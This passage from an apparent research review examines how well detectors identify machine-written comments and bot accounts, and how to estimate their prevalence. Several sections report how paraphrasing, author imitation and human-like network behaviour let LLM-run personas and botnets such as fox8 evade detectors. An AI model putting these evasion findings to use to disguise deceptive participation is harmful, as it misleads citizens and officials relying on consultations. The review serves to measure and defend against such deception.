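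A 2026 study cited by Janga and Zhan tested 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents. It found false-positive rates from 0% to 100% and identified editing style as a cause of confusion. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares academic writing by non-native authors before and after professional editing. The more an editor revised a text, the closer two predictability scores moved to the machine range, while other detectors' scores moved away from it. Professional editing may therefore make an author more or less likely to face a false accusation, depending on the detector.

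A low average rate can also hide a high rate for one group. Janga and Zhan's simple predictability score flagged 13% of 50-token encyclopaedia passages and under 1% of news passages at the same threshold. Results also differ by language. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports a sensitivity of 71% for Pangram 4 and 36% for the open detector on the non-English part of its benchmark. A consultation that accepts comments in several languages would need to calibrate its detector separately for each.

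Many citizens write a comment themselves and ask a chatbot to improve it. If the goal is to find invented participants, flagging such a comment is a false alarm, and detectors differ in how often they flag text edited this way. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test on research abstracts. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015. After AI had lightly refined human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64–80% of them and GPTZero 38–49%.

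Newer classifiers try to measure how much a machine was involved in writing a text. EditLens, an open model that Thai and colleagues published in 2026, gives each text a score from 0 to 1. Pangram uses its technology. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores above 0.63 as machine-written and the range between as edited. The word "notably" appeared 27 times as often in the paper's edited texts as in human texts, a difference that general measures of style do not detect.

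These middle verdicts are less dependable than the extremes. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT. But GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted its "mixed" verdicts as AI use and accepted less confident ones. Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* (2026) reports that Turnitin, tested on 81 essays, appeared to overstate light AI use and understate heavy use.

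### Human readers

Ordinary readers are unreliable at spotting machine-written text. Pagan and colleagues cite research in which people overlooked its linguistic and emotional signs, and a 2025 study in which machine-written social media conversations passed as human.

Practice makes people much better at detecting machine-generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found in 2025 that people who often use ChatGPT for writing are accurate and robust detectors, and a panel of such readers can outperform automated tools in a controlled test. Part of the panel's advantage comes from voting. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 99% of the time. The gain shrinks if they share a false belief, such as that only machines write tidy paragraphs.

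Jabarian and Imas note that expert reading does not scale. If five readers spent two minutes each on 10,000 comments, they would need about 1,670 hours in total, close to a full working year for one person. An official could reserve such a panel for a random sample or for comments that might change a decision. When a comment has only twenty words, expert readers have as little evidence to work with as software does.

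### What happens when someone disguises the text

The tests so far mostly used unedited model output. When Epoch AI asked the same three models to imitate particular authors, Pangram missed 10% of the passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The detectors kept their default settings, so their false-positive rates stayed at 0%, 0% and 4%. By genre, the detectors missed 1–5% of imitated fiction, 4–19% of blog posts and 24–29% of scientific writing. Planning objections and technical comments may be closer to scientific writing, but none of these studies tested them.

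Tests of rewriting software give more contradictory results. After Jabarian and Imas ran their machine-generated texts through one commercial rewriter, GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres and Originality.ai missed up to 21% of the shorter ones, while Pangram caught nearly as many as before. Pangram 4 caught 98.83% of texts from 13 rewriters, according to the company's own figures, reported by The Decoder. But in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram and GPTZero caught fewer than 4% of machine rewrites that had been further rewritten.

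Averaging over many tools cannot explain the gap, because if each of the 13 rewriters counts equally, even the most successful one escaped Pangram 4 at most 15% of the time. The two results must therefore come from different rewriters, kinds of text or detector versions. A developer can train on the output of rewriters it knows, so its own test is good evidence about those rewriters but weak evidence about others. The University of Florida (2026) reports that Traynor and co-authors found commercial detectors neither effective nor robust, and "poorly suited" to high-stakes use.

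Honest people also use rewriting software, and *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) applies the same changes to human texts, using thresholds that flag 1% of them before alteration. After paraphrasing, Binoculars flagged 14% of the human texts, and three versions of Fast-DetectGPT, another predictability method, flagged 7–20%. Two trained classifiers flagged 3% and 7%. An observer who raises the threshold to protect these writers will catch fewer machine texts, and tests that alter only machine text do not measure this loss.

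On social media, detectors face text that is both disguised and short. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) collected messages by 6,326 Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages and had two open models write replies imitating each user. The machine replies averaged 136 characters, or about 25 English words. Five existing detectors had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.70. The classifier that was 98% accurate in Sun and colleagues' tests scored lowest.

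Trokhymovych and colleagues then trained new classifiers on such imitations, and the AUROC rose to about 0.97. But the same classifiers reached only 0.72 on posts by real Twitter bots that used language models. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these values imply the following sensitivities at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Detector and texts | AUROC | Implied sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
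| Best existing detector, imitated users | 0.70 | 6% |
| Retrained classifier, imitated users | 0.97 | 63% |
| Retrained classifier, real Twitter bots | 0.72 | 7% |

Retraining thus restored most of the detector's power against the imitations in the study but little of it against operators outside the study. Some of this shortfall may come from the change of platform, and some of the bots' posts may not have been machine-written. The comparison also favored the detector in one way, because researchers had identified these bots from messages that revealed them as bots, which means their operators were careless.

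Two other studies show that retraining has limits. Pagan and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each way of adapting their social media replies, but tuning the replies for human style still cut accuracy from at least 85% to 70–80%. In the Kazakh study, the classifier caught 99% of text from models in its training set, but only 46% and 61% of text from two models built for Kazakh. When the researchers added those two models to the training set, detection of their text fell to 41% and 44%, and detection of text from the original models fell to 65%. The added models' output was short and so similar to human Kazakh that the classifier could not learn a stable boundary between them.

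### Why benchmarks are upper bounds

Detectors have kept pace with new chatbots when people use them in the ordinary way. Epoch AI's test included models only weeks or months old, and all three products caught at least 99% of their plain output. Developers retrain their detectors often, and one says its version 3.3 is better at recognising the latest models and three times as good as its predecessor on the company's internal collection of texts meant to evade detection. Most citizens have no reason to disguise their drafts, so these gains apply to their submissions.

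An operator who wants to hide has the advantage of choosing last. The developer must release a detector before seeing the text it will face, while the operator can respond to the released version. Let *s*(0) be the detector's sensitivity to unadapted text and *s*(*k*) its sensitivity after some change *k*. Leaving the text alone is always one of the operator's options, so at a fixed threshold

smallest *s*(*k*) ≤ *s*(0)

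A benchmark of unadapted text measures *s*(0), so it gives an upper bound on the detector's performance against an operator who chooses well, provided the lengths, languages and subjects are the same. Most benchmarks use longer texts than a typical comment, which usually widens the gap between benchmark and actual performance. Operators can also choose badly. In some of the tests by Pagan and colleagues, attempts to make replies more human made them easier to detect. A new version of the detector makes old disguises less effective, so an operator who runs personas for months has to keep adapting, and the posts already published can be tested again.

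The bound limits what an official can infer when a detector flags nothing. Suppose a detector with 97% sensitivity on unedited chatbot text flags none of 10,000 comments of suitable length. The official can be confident that hardly anyone pasted in an unedited chatbot draft. But if disguising the text reduces sensitivity to 5%, 50 disguised comments would all go unflagged about 8% of the time.

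## Finding and measuring a small machine-written share in a large debate

An official who cannot tell which comments a machine wrote may still be able to show that some are machine-written, or to estimate how many. These three tasks need different amounts of evidence. Evidence too weak to classify any single comment can add up over a million comments. The strength of the combined evidence depends on how rare the machine comments are, how much they differ from ordinary comments, and how well the observer knows what ordinary comments look like.

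### Showing that machine text is present

Statisticians call a collection a sparse mixture when nearly all its items come from one source and a few come from another. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) credits the mathematician Yuri Ingster, and later Jiashun Jin independently, with working out when an observer can tell whether any items from the second source are present. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, gave a test that works wherever any test can, even if the observer does not know how many unusual items there are or how unusual they are.

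Suppose a detector scores *n* posts, and the scores of human posts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Machine posts follow the same curve, shifted up by *μ*. Write the number of machine posts as *n*^(1 − *β*), with *β* between ½ and 1, and write the shift as *μ* = √(2*r* ln *n*). A larger *β* means rarer machine posts, and a larger *r* means more conspicuous ones. As *n* grows, the best test becomes perfectly reliable if *r* is above a boundary, and every test fails if *r* is below it:

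boundary = *β* − ½, if *β* is at most ¾

boundary = (1 − √(1 − *β*))², if *β* is above ¾

If 100 of a million posts are machine-written, *β* is 2/3, because the cube root of a million is 100. The boundary is then 1/6, which corresponds to a shift of about 2.1 standard deviations. Picking out the machine posts requires a larger shift. Half of them score above a cut-off equal to the shift, but so do roughly *n*^(1 − *r*) human posts. The machine posts above the cut-off outnumber the human ones only if *r* exceeds *β*, which requires a shift of about 4.3. At that shift, 50 machine posts and about 9 human ones score above the cut-off, compared with 50 and about 16,000 at a shift of 2.1.

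Adding up all the scores would not reveal 100 such posts. They raise the total by about 215, while chance alone moves it by about 1,000. The evidence is among the highest scores, and Donoho and Jin's test, higher criticism, looks for it there. They took the name from the statistician John Tukey, who told of a young researcher proud of 11 significant results from 250 tests, when chance alone should have produced 12.5. For a given cut-off, let *α* be the share of human posts that normally score above it. The test compares this with the share of all posts that do, divides the excess by its chance variation, and takes the largest result over many cut-offs:

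higher criticism = largest value of √*n* × (share above the cut-off − *α*) / √(*α*(1 − *α*))

The boundary is exact only for extremely large debates. With a million posts, detection becomes gradually easier as the shift increases past 2.1. At a shift of 2.1, about 9 human posts and fewer than 2 machine posts would score above 4.3, and the machine posts would be hard to notice because the human count alone varies by about 3. At a shift of 3, the evidence becomes fairly clear, because about 3 human posts and 7 machine posts would score above 4.5.

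More machine posts also make detection easier. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated a million items of which about 1,000 were shifted by 2 standard deviations. Over 100 repetitions, the higher criticism test gave values well separated from those it gave when nothing was shifted. This is because, with normally distributed scores, about 233 ordinary items and 67 shifted ones score above 3.5, and an excess of 67 is more than four times the standard deviation of the ordinary count. An observer could be confident that some items were shifted, but more than three-quarters of the items above the cut-off would be ordinary.

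### How well the observer must know human writing

These results assume that the scores are independent and that the observer knows exactly how human scores are distributed. The second assumption is very hard to meet. The best existing detector in Trokhymovych and colleagues' test of short replies had an AUROC of 0.70, which corresponds to machine posts scoring about 0.74 standard deviations higher than human posts on average. In theory, even this weak detector could reveal 4,000 machine posts in a million, since they would raise the total score by about 3,000, three times its chance variation. But they would raise the average score by only 0.003 standard deviations. The average would rise just as much if the people in this debate wrote very slightly more formally than the people whose texts the observer used for comparison.

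Evidence from the highest scores has a similar weakness. The bell curve predicts that 3.4 human posts in a million will score above 4.5, but real scores need not follow a bell curve that far out. To check, the observer would need many millions of posts known to be human from a comparable debate. Geneticists have a related problem when they test thousands of genes at once. For that problem, Donoho and Jin follow the statistician Bradley Efron in rescaling the scores by their own average and spread. In a debate, this would remove the effect of a harmless difference in formality, but it would not correct the shape of the tail, and it would hide a machine share large enough to move the average.

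Comments are not independent when people copy each other. If thirty members of a residents' association send in the same template and it happens to score 4.6, the observer sees thirty additional high scores even though no machine was involved. Grouping near-identical comments first, as Spangher and colleagues did for US regulations, removes the most obvious cases.

Kashtan and Kipnis (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, applied higher criticism to the reverse problem, finding a few human sentences in an article that ChatGPT had otherwise written. They measured how improbable each sentence was under a small open model, compared it with machine sentences of the same length, and combined the results. The method had some power when people had written 10% of the sentences in a 50-sentence article. It did not work on sentences of about ten tokens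 or fewer.

A human editor also revised 18 machine-written biographies, changing between 10% and 29% of the sentences. All 18 scored higher after editing. With the better of two scoring models, 12 of the edited versions passed the usual 5% threshold for significance, but so did 3 of the unedited ones, when chance should have produced about one. A slightly wrong assumed baseline would produce this kind of excess, but 18 articles are too few to be sure that it did.

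Kashtan and Kipnis call the search for machine text in human writing the mirror image of their problem and expect many of their insights to carry over. But they could have ChatGPT write as many articles as they needed to learn how its sentences usually score, and there is no similar way to get a large number of new comments that are guaranteed to be human.

### Correcting the flagged share

To estimate how much machine text there is, an observer can start from the share of texts that a detector flags. This share is made up of correct and false flags. With prevalence *p*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*, it equals *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Solving for *p* gives a formula named after the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

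prevalence = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity flags 2.5% of the posts in a debate.

| False-positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 0% |

Collecting more posts hardly helps. With a million posts, chance moves the first estimate by only about 0.04 percentage points either way, but raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% moves it by 1.3 points. The observer instead needs more texts known to be human. Measuring a false-positive rate of 2% to within a tenth of a point takes about 75,000 such texts, and they must resemble the posts in the debate. Sensitivity matters less when machine text is rare. Lowering it from 80% to 60% would raise the first estimate from 1.9% to 2.5%.

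Sun and colleagues' classifier, which was 98% accurate on their own test texts, flagged 2.45% of Reddit comments in July 2024. Its false-positive rate on 53,321 human texts from Reddit was 1.70%. If its sensitivity was also 98%, about 0.8% of the comments were machine-written, a third of the flagged share. But the classifier flagged only 1.31% of comments from January 2022, before ChatGPT existed. If that was the true false-positive rate, the estimate rises to 1.2%. The two rates differ by more than chance would explain, so the 53,321 human texts differed somewhat from the comments people were posting in 2022.

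### When human writing changes

A control collection also becomes less suitable with time. Texts from before 2022 are the only large supply that is almost certainly human, but they show how people wrote before they had read much machine prose. If people have since picked up phrases common in chatbot output, a detector will flag human writing more often, and an observer who still uses the old false-positive rate will count the extra false positives as machine text.

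A small rise in the false-positive rate can make a debate with no machine text appear to contain some. If the rate rises from 1% to 1.5% but the correction still uses 1%, the estimated prevalence is 0.6%. The rate can also fall, because some writers now avoid phrases that readers associate with chatbots, and the correction then underestimates prevalence.

Collecting more posts cannot determine the machine-written share, because the share of posts a detector flags is one number that depends on three unknowns, the machine-written share and the detector's two error rates. Adding a second detector gives three numbers (the shares that both flag, that only the first flags and that only the second flags), but its own two error rates bring the unknowns to five. The observer has to get the missing information from outside the debate.

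A better control would be recent texts that people wrote under observation, but these are expensive. AITDNA, a collection published in 2026, contains 95 texts that recruited authors wrote without AI. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its false-positive rate could be as high as 3%, which is more than most estimates of the machine share on Reddit or X.

### Estimating a share from word frequencies

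Weixin Liang and colleagues use word frequencies to estimate the machine-written share of a collection without labelling individual documents. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of machine sentences on some subject. If it appears in 1.4% of the sentences in a new collection, a machine share of 10% would explain the rise. The estimate does not identify which sentences machines wrote, and it can be accurate even though the word is a very poor clue to whether any one sentence is machine-written.

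The full method, which Liang sets out in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, combines many words. The researchers collect texts from before ChatGPT and have a language model write texts for the same purpose. They use both to estimate how probable each sentence's words are in human writing, *P*(*x*), and in machine writing, *Q*(*x*). They then look for the share *a* that makes the new collection as a whole most probable, which means choosing *a* to maximise

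sum over all sentences of log((1 − *a*)*P*(*x*) + *a**Q*(*x*))

Finally, they test the method on mixtures of human and machine text in known proportions. For peer reviews at machine-learning conferences, the estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. Using adjectives worked better than using adverbs, verbs or nouns. Three detectors that judge texts individually did much worse on the same task, giving almost the same estimate whatever the true share.

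In reviews for one 2024 conference, a sentence was 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous" as before and 9.8 times as likely to contain "commendable". Over the same period, the method detected no significant rise in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals, which is a useful check because a general change in academic English should have affected both. The researchers also found that proofreading with ChatGPT could not by itself explain the increase at the conferences.

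An error of two percentage points matters little for the financial complaints, where the estimate was 18%, but it is twice as large as a share of 1%. The method is also as vulnerable to changes in human writing as the Rogan–Gladen correction, because each word is in effect a weak detector whose false-positive rate is the word's frequency among people. In the first example, if people had begun to use "meticulous" in 1.2% of sentences, the true machine share would be about 5% instead of 10%. The estimate also depends on the machine texts resembling those in the collection. If a campaign's operator fine-tuned a model on ordinary people's posts, its texts would have different word frequencies, and the estimate would miss much of the campaign.

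### A quarter of the open web

The most thorough measurement so far covers the public web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, from October 2026, uses 5,118,347 pages from 505,974 domains, drawn from 71 snapshots that Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, took between January 2019 and August 2026. The researchers grouped domains into six tiers by how well linked they are and sampled each tier separately, so that the few most prominent sites were properly represented. They then weighted the results to match all pages in the archive. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text.

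They tested five detectors and used two. An open model from Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars scored the pages containing English. They left out the commercial Pangram 4 because it tended to miss the same texts as the open model, so using both would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

The 30 snapshots from before 2022 served as a control. The researchers had set the open model's threshold to flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. These false positives clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates caused them. Anyone who assumed that the benchmark's 1% false-positive rate held for the web would have wrongly reported a good deal of machine text in 2019.

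The researchers had to estimate sensitivity from collections of known machine text. For the open model on English, the estimates ranged from 66% to 100% depending on the collection. The researchers excluded a collection that overlapped with the model's training data. Including it would have made the detector look more sensitive and lowered the estimated prevalence by about a fifth.

A Bayesian model then estimated the prevalence and the error rates together. It allowed false-positive rates to vary with a page's language, length, domain type and place in the web's network of links, and it allowed both false-positive and false-negative rates to shift once after 2021. For August 2026, it estimated that 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% credible interval from 22.9% to 24.4%.

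| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All | 23.6% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com domains | 29.5% |
| .gov domains | 5.8% |
| Best-linked tier | 11.6% |
| Least-linked tier | 27.5% |

Growth has also sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025 to 8.1 points a year since.

The interval is narrow because it is calculated as if the model's assumptions were correct. Fifteen versions of the model that allowed a single shift in the error rates gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no shift gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a pilot on part of the data, the researchers let the false-positive rate drift gradually, and the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The data could not distinguish this version from the one with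 a single shift. Even with five million pages, a rise in flags may mean more machine text or more false alarms. A large increase in machine text since 2022 is beyond reasonable doubt, but the 24% figure depends on assuming that the detectors' error rates changed only once.

The second detector, Binoculars, flagged only 8–13% of the pages that the open model flagged in the latest snapshots, although it had detected at least a third of the machine texts in every benchmark. It therefore did little to narrow the estimate, which depends mainly on one detector.

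Other estimates of machine-written web text differ partly because they measure different things. The researchers compare their result with two others. The Pew Research Center's figure of 10% covers English pages and is not corrected for errors. The company Graphite classed nearly half of newly published English articles as mainly machine-written, but new articles contain more machine text than existing pages, most of which are older. The researchers also cite a study that found AI use in roughly 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, mostly in small local papers.

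### Reddit, X and Quora

None of this shows how much machine text is on social media, because many large platforms block Common Crawl and the minimum length excludes most individual posts. Three studies have measured platforms directly, all with data ending in 2024.

Sun and colleagues applied their classifier to about 980,000 Reddit comments and 245,000 Quora answers. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) collected 38 million comments from 51 Reddit communities. It kept only the 9 million with at least 250 tokens and counted a comment as machine-written only if Fast-DetectGPT gave it a probability of at least 99%. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined 24.7 million X posts about the US presidential election, using a classifier trained on 12,000 human posts about the 2020 election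 and 12,000 imitations by four language models.

| Study | Texts | Date | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Reddit comments | July 2024 | 2.45% |
| Sun and colleagues | Quora answers | August 2023, the peak | 38.95% |
| Sun and colleagues | Quora answers | September–October 2024 | About 20% |
| La Cava and colleagues | Long comments in r/teenagers | February 2023, the peak | 8.46% |
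| La Cava and colleagues | Long comments in r/politics | September 2023, the peak | 1.28% |
| Chen and colleagues | Election posts on X | July–September 2024 | 1.37% |

These are all flagged shares without a Rogan–Gladen correction. Correcting the Quora figure would barely change it, because the classifier's false-positive rate there was 1.36%, but correcting the X figure could reduce it to almost zero. The classifier's score on its test posts implies that it misjudged about 4% of them. Its false-positive rate on the election posts must have been lower, since it flagged only 1.37% of them, but nobody measured it. The true share was close to zero if that rate was near 1.37%, and 1.4% if the rate was zero and sensitivity was 96%.

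La Cava and colleagues chose a strict threshold to avoid false flags, so they probably missed much of the machine text, and they call their estimate very conservative. But their peaks overstate the typical level, because each is the highest of up to 36 monthly figures. In their five discussion communities, which are the most relevant to public debate and include r/politics and r/changemyview, the estimated machine-written share never exceeded 1.28% in any month. They suggest that people go there to express their own views and so have less reason to use a chatbot to write.

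The fall of almost half on Quora is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues suggest that Quora's launch of its own chatbot service in 2023 encouraged machine-written answers and that users then lost interest. A classifier that misses text from newer models would produce the same pattern, but this one was at least 92% accurate on nine models it had not been trained on, which makes that explanation less likely. Current shares are probably higher on all three platforms, because machine text has spread quickly on the web since January 2025.

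### Why none of these figures counts deceptive participation

The estimates above describe texts, not the people who posted them. The 39% on Quora may come almost entirely from real users who pasted in a chatbot's answer, and the 24% on the web includes pages that a person wrote and a machine edited. None of these figures include sockpuppet comments typed by hand.

The share of texts that are machine-written can also differ from the share of participants who post them. Chen and colleagues found that about 3% of the accounts that posted any flagged text posted 80% of it. These accounts might belong to busy operators, enthusiastic chatbot users, or people whose own style triggers the classifier.

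The correction for errors makes the problem worse because it uses the detector's sensitivity to ordinary machine text. Suppose LLM personas write 10,000 of a million posts, disguised so well that a detector catches only 5% of them. The detector also flags 2% of human posts, and the observer believes its sensitivity is 80%. The personas then raise the flagged share by only 0.03 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is about 400 machine-written posts. If 10,000 citizens had instead posted undisguised chatbot drafts, the estimate would have been 10,000.

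## Identifying bots and sockpuppets from account behaviour

An account's creation date, posting rhythm and contacts may show that software runs it, even if every post reads like a person's. Bot detection usually judges accounts one at a time, but finding sockpuppets requires comparing accounts, because a real person may be running each one.

### How bot classifiers work

Researchers describe an account by a list of numbers called features. Profile features include the account's age, its number of followers and whether its owner has replaced the default picture. Timing features cover how often and how regularly the account posts. Network features record whom it follows, answers and reposts. Content features count hashtags and links or measure vocabulary.

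*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends using entropy to measure how varied an account's actions are. An account that divides its activity equally between posting, replying and reposting has an entropy of 1.58 bits, the maximum for three actions. One that reposts 98% of the time and posts and replies 1% of the time each has an entropy of about 0.16 bits, which suggests that a simple program runs it.

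Supervised classifiers are trained on accounts that people have already labelled as bots or humans. Many are random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on an account's features. The best-known classifier was Botometer, from Indiana University, which used over 1,000 features and gave each Twitter account a score. The Pew Research Center used it in 2018 to estimate that automated accounts posted two-thirds of tweets linking to popular websites.

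Graph-based methods also use data about an account's contacts, meaning the accounts it is linked to. A graph neural network starts with each account's features and repeatedly combines them with those of its contacts. After two rounds, an account's features also reflect the contacts of its contacts. A bot with an ordinary profile may then stand out because most of its contacts look like bots.

### The dispute over Botometer

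Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected daily Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. They mostly chose easy cases: American and German members of parliament, bots that openly declared themselves, and accounts from the tool's own training data. Botometer separated American politicians from bots with an AUROC of 0.93, but German politicians from bots with an AUROC of 0.77.

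One test of Botometer assumed that 15% of Twitter accounts were bots and used a threshold from an earlier study. Only 59% of the accounts Botometer flagged were bots, and it missed about 80% of all bots. With German politicians as the human group, 24% of the flagged accounts were bots, and Botometer missed about 90% of all bots.

These results imply false-positive rates of only about 2.5% and 6%. Many of Botometer's flags were wrong largely because it detected so few bots. If it had detected 80% of them at a false-positive rate of 2.5%, about 85% of its flags would have been correct.

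The scores were also unstable. At the same threshold, the classification of 27% of the self-declared bots and 7% of the German politicians switched between bot and human at least once during the three months, so a study based on one day's scores would be hard to replicate.

Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians the tool had flagged and found one who automatically copied her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had barely used their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accepted that a newer version of Botometer performed better, but thought its training data for languages other than English was still inadequate.

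In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Gallwitz and Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and found no bots among them. They concluded that research based on Botometer had investigated only false positives and artefacts.

Some of Botometer's developers replied in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They object that Gallwitz and Kreil classified automated news-headline accounts as human, while many detectors count any partly automated account as a bot. They also object to judging a whole field by one tool. Both objections are fair, but they do little to defend the studies in question. Gallwitz and Kreil reported that most of the accounts they inspected showed no trace of automation, and readers of an election study do not expect "social bots" to include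 a newspaper's headline feed.

### Benchmarks that one question can solve

Developers could point to high accuracy on labelled collections of accounts. To examine the source of that accuracy, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, trained decision trees with at most four successive tests and compared them with the best published detector for each collection. The trees came within five percentage points of the detector's accuracy on seven of ten collections, and within ten points on nine.

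In one widely used collection of Twitter accounts, checking only whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" distinguished bots from humans with 98% accuracy. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, and all of them had used the word. In another collection, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, five percentage points below the best detector. Its creators had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

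Bots are probably not this easy to recognise, because classifiers trained on some collections often fail on others. Hays and colleagues trained random forests on all the collections but one and tested them on the one left out. On six of the ten collections, the average of the accuracy on bots and the accuracy on humans was between 52% and 57%, where guessing gives 50%. The classifiers did best on collections that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

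Cresci and colleagues call it unfair to compare a rule fitted to one collection with a general-purpose tool. But Hays and colleagues used their rules to show how little the collections could test, and explicitly did not offer them as detectors. The developers make a stronger argument that bots come in botnets, groups that one operator creates for one purpose, so any sample of known bots will have peculiarities, and nobody can draw a random sample of bots that are still hidden. Better data collection can therefore reduce the problem but not remove it. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* suggests comparing bots with people who post just as often, so that a classifier cannot succeed by flagging busy accounts.

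The two sides disagree mostly about who is to blame for the failures of bot detection. Cresci and colleagues themselves call detection "nowhere near to being a solved problem" and note that researchers have reported failures since 2013. They also point out that the critics tested only supervised classifiers and ignored methods that compare groups of accounts.

### After platforms restricted their data

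This dispute is now largely historical because Twitter ended free data access for researchers in 2023. Botometer depended on that access and can now only look up scores calculated from older data. No public tool with the same reach has replaced it, and platforms keep their own detection systems secret. Outside researchers have turned to old datasets, simulations and more open networks such as Telegram and Bluesky, and to looking for signs of coordination between accounts.

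Studies that reuse old datasets inherit their flaws. Katyal (2026), in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, trained a random forest on 2,432 real Twitter accounts, with account ages measured as of January 2018. Features from the account's profile and history gave an AUROC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for text features. Altering the bots' tweets to resemble human ones in their use of links, hashtags and capitals lowered the text classifier's AUROC from 0.842 to 0.785 but did not change that of the profile and history classifier.

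That second result was certain in advance, because editing a tweet cannot change the account's age. The high AUROC is also doubtful evidence about hidden bots, because Twitter had verified 46% of the humans in this collection and about 1% of the bots. A classifier could use verification status as the kind of shortcut that Hays and colleagues warned about.

Simulations avoid both the problem of uncertain labels and the ethical objection to releasing disguised bots among real users. *BotVerse* (Allegrini and Spognardi, 2026) keeps its LLM-run accounts in an isolated environment and supplies them with live posts from Bluesky. Real examples of such accounts are so scarce that *TRACE-Bot* (Wang and Lin, 2026) tested a new detector on a botnet from 2023 and a simulation from 2024.

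### Tests on accounts run by language models

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found a botnet on Twitter by searching for the phrase "as an ai language model", which ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. The phrase appeared in tweets by 9,112 accounts, but in a sample of 100 accounts, about three-quarters were probably people quoting the chatbot. Several of the rest kept linking to the same three websites. Yang and Menczer followed those links to 1,140 accounts that mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and named the botnet fox8 after one of the sites.

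Botometer identified almost none of the bots. Most were over seven years old, which made them look genuine. On average, 26% of a bot's tweets were original posts, 36% were replies and 38% were reposts. An account with this mix would have an entropy of 1.56 bits, close to the maximum. The bots could be recognised because so many of them had similar mixes, while human accounts varied widely. The bots also followed and replied to each other unusually often.

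Yang and Menczer then averaged the scores that OpenAI's text detector gave to each account's tweets. This worked fairly well on a collection with equal numbers of fox8 bots and humans. But on 1,986 randomly chosen accounts with English tweets, the same threshold flagged 815, or 41%. The researchers checked the 250 highest-scoring of these accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave high scores even to "thank you" and "amen".

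In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) combined 1,907 real Reddit users with 1,000 simulated bots running on GPT-4o-mini. They modelled the bots' activity on statistics from real users and trained established types of detector from scratch on each dataset. The table compares the detectors' accuracy with that of always guessing the more common label.

| Method | Cresci-15 (real accounts) | TwiBot-20 (real accounts) | BotSim-24 (real humans, simulated bots) |
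|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the more common label | 63% | 56% | 66% |
| Random forest, profile features | 97% | 85% | 76% |
| Neural network, text only | 96% | 71% | 51% |
| BotRGCN, a graph-based method | 99% | 87% | 90% |

The text method did worse on BotSim-24 than labelling every account human. Profile features still helped, but their advantage over that simple rule shrank to ten points. The graph-based method appears to have remained accurate, but Qiao and colleagues identify a flaw in the test that probably explains part of its success. The human activity was recorded beforehand, so no person ever replied to a bot, and the method could learn to identify bots by the missing replies. When the researchers reversed some of the links to imitate such replies, accuracy at first fell.

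Graph-based methods also do worse when bots have more realistic contacts. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mixed 1,000 real human accounts with 1,000 simulated bots. Three graph-based detectors were 86–88% accurate when the bots did not specifically imitate human networks, and 71–74% accurate when they did. The study's figures may be unreliable, because three of its profile-based detectors have exactly the same scores on two different simulated botnets.

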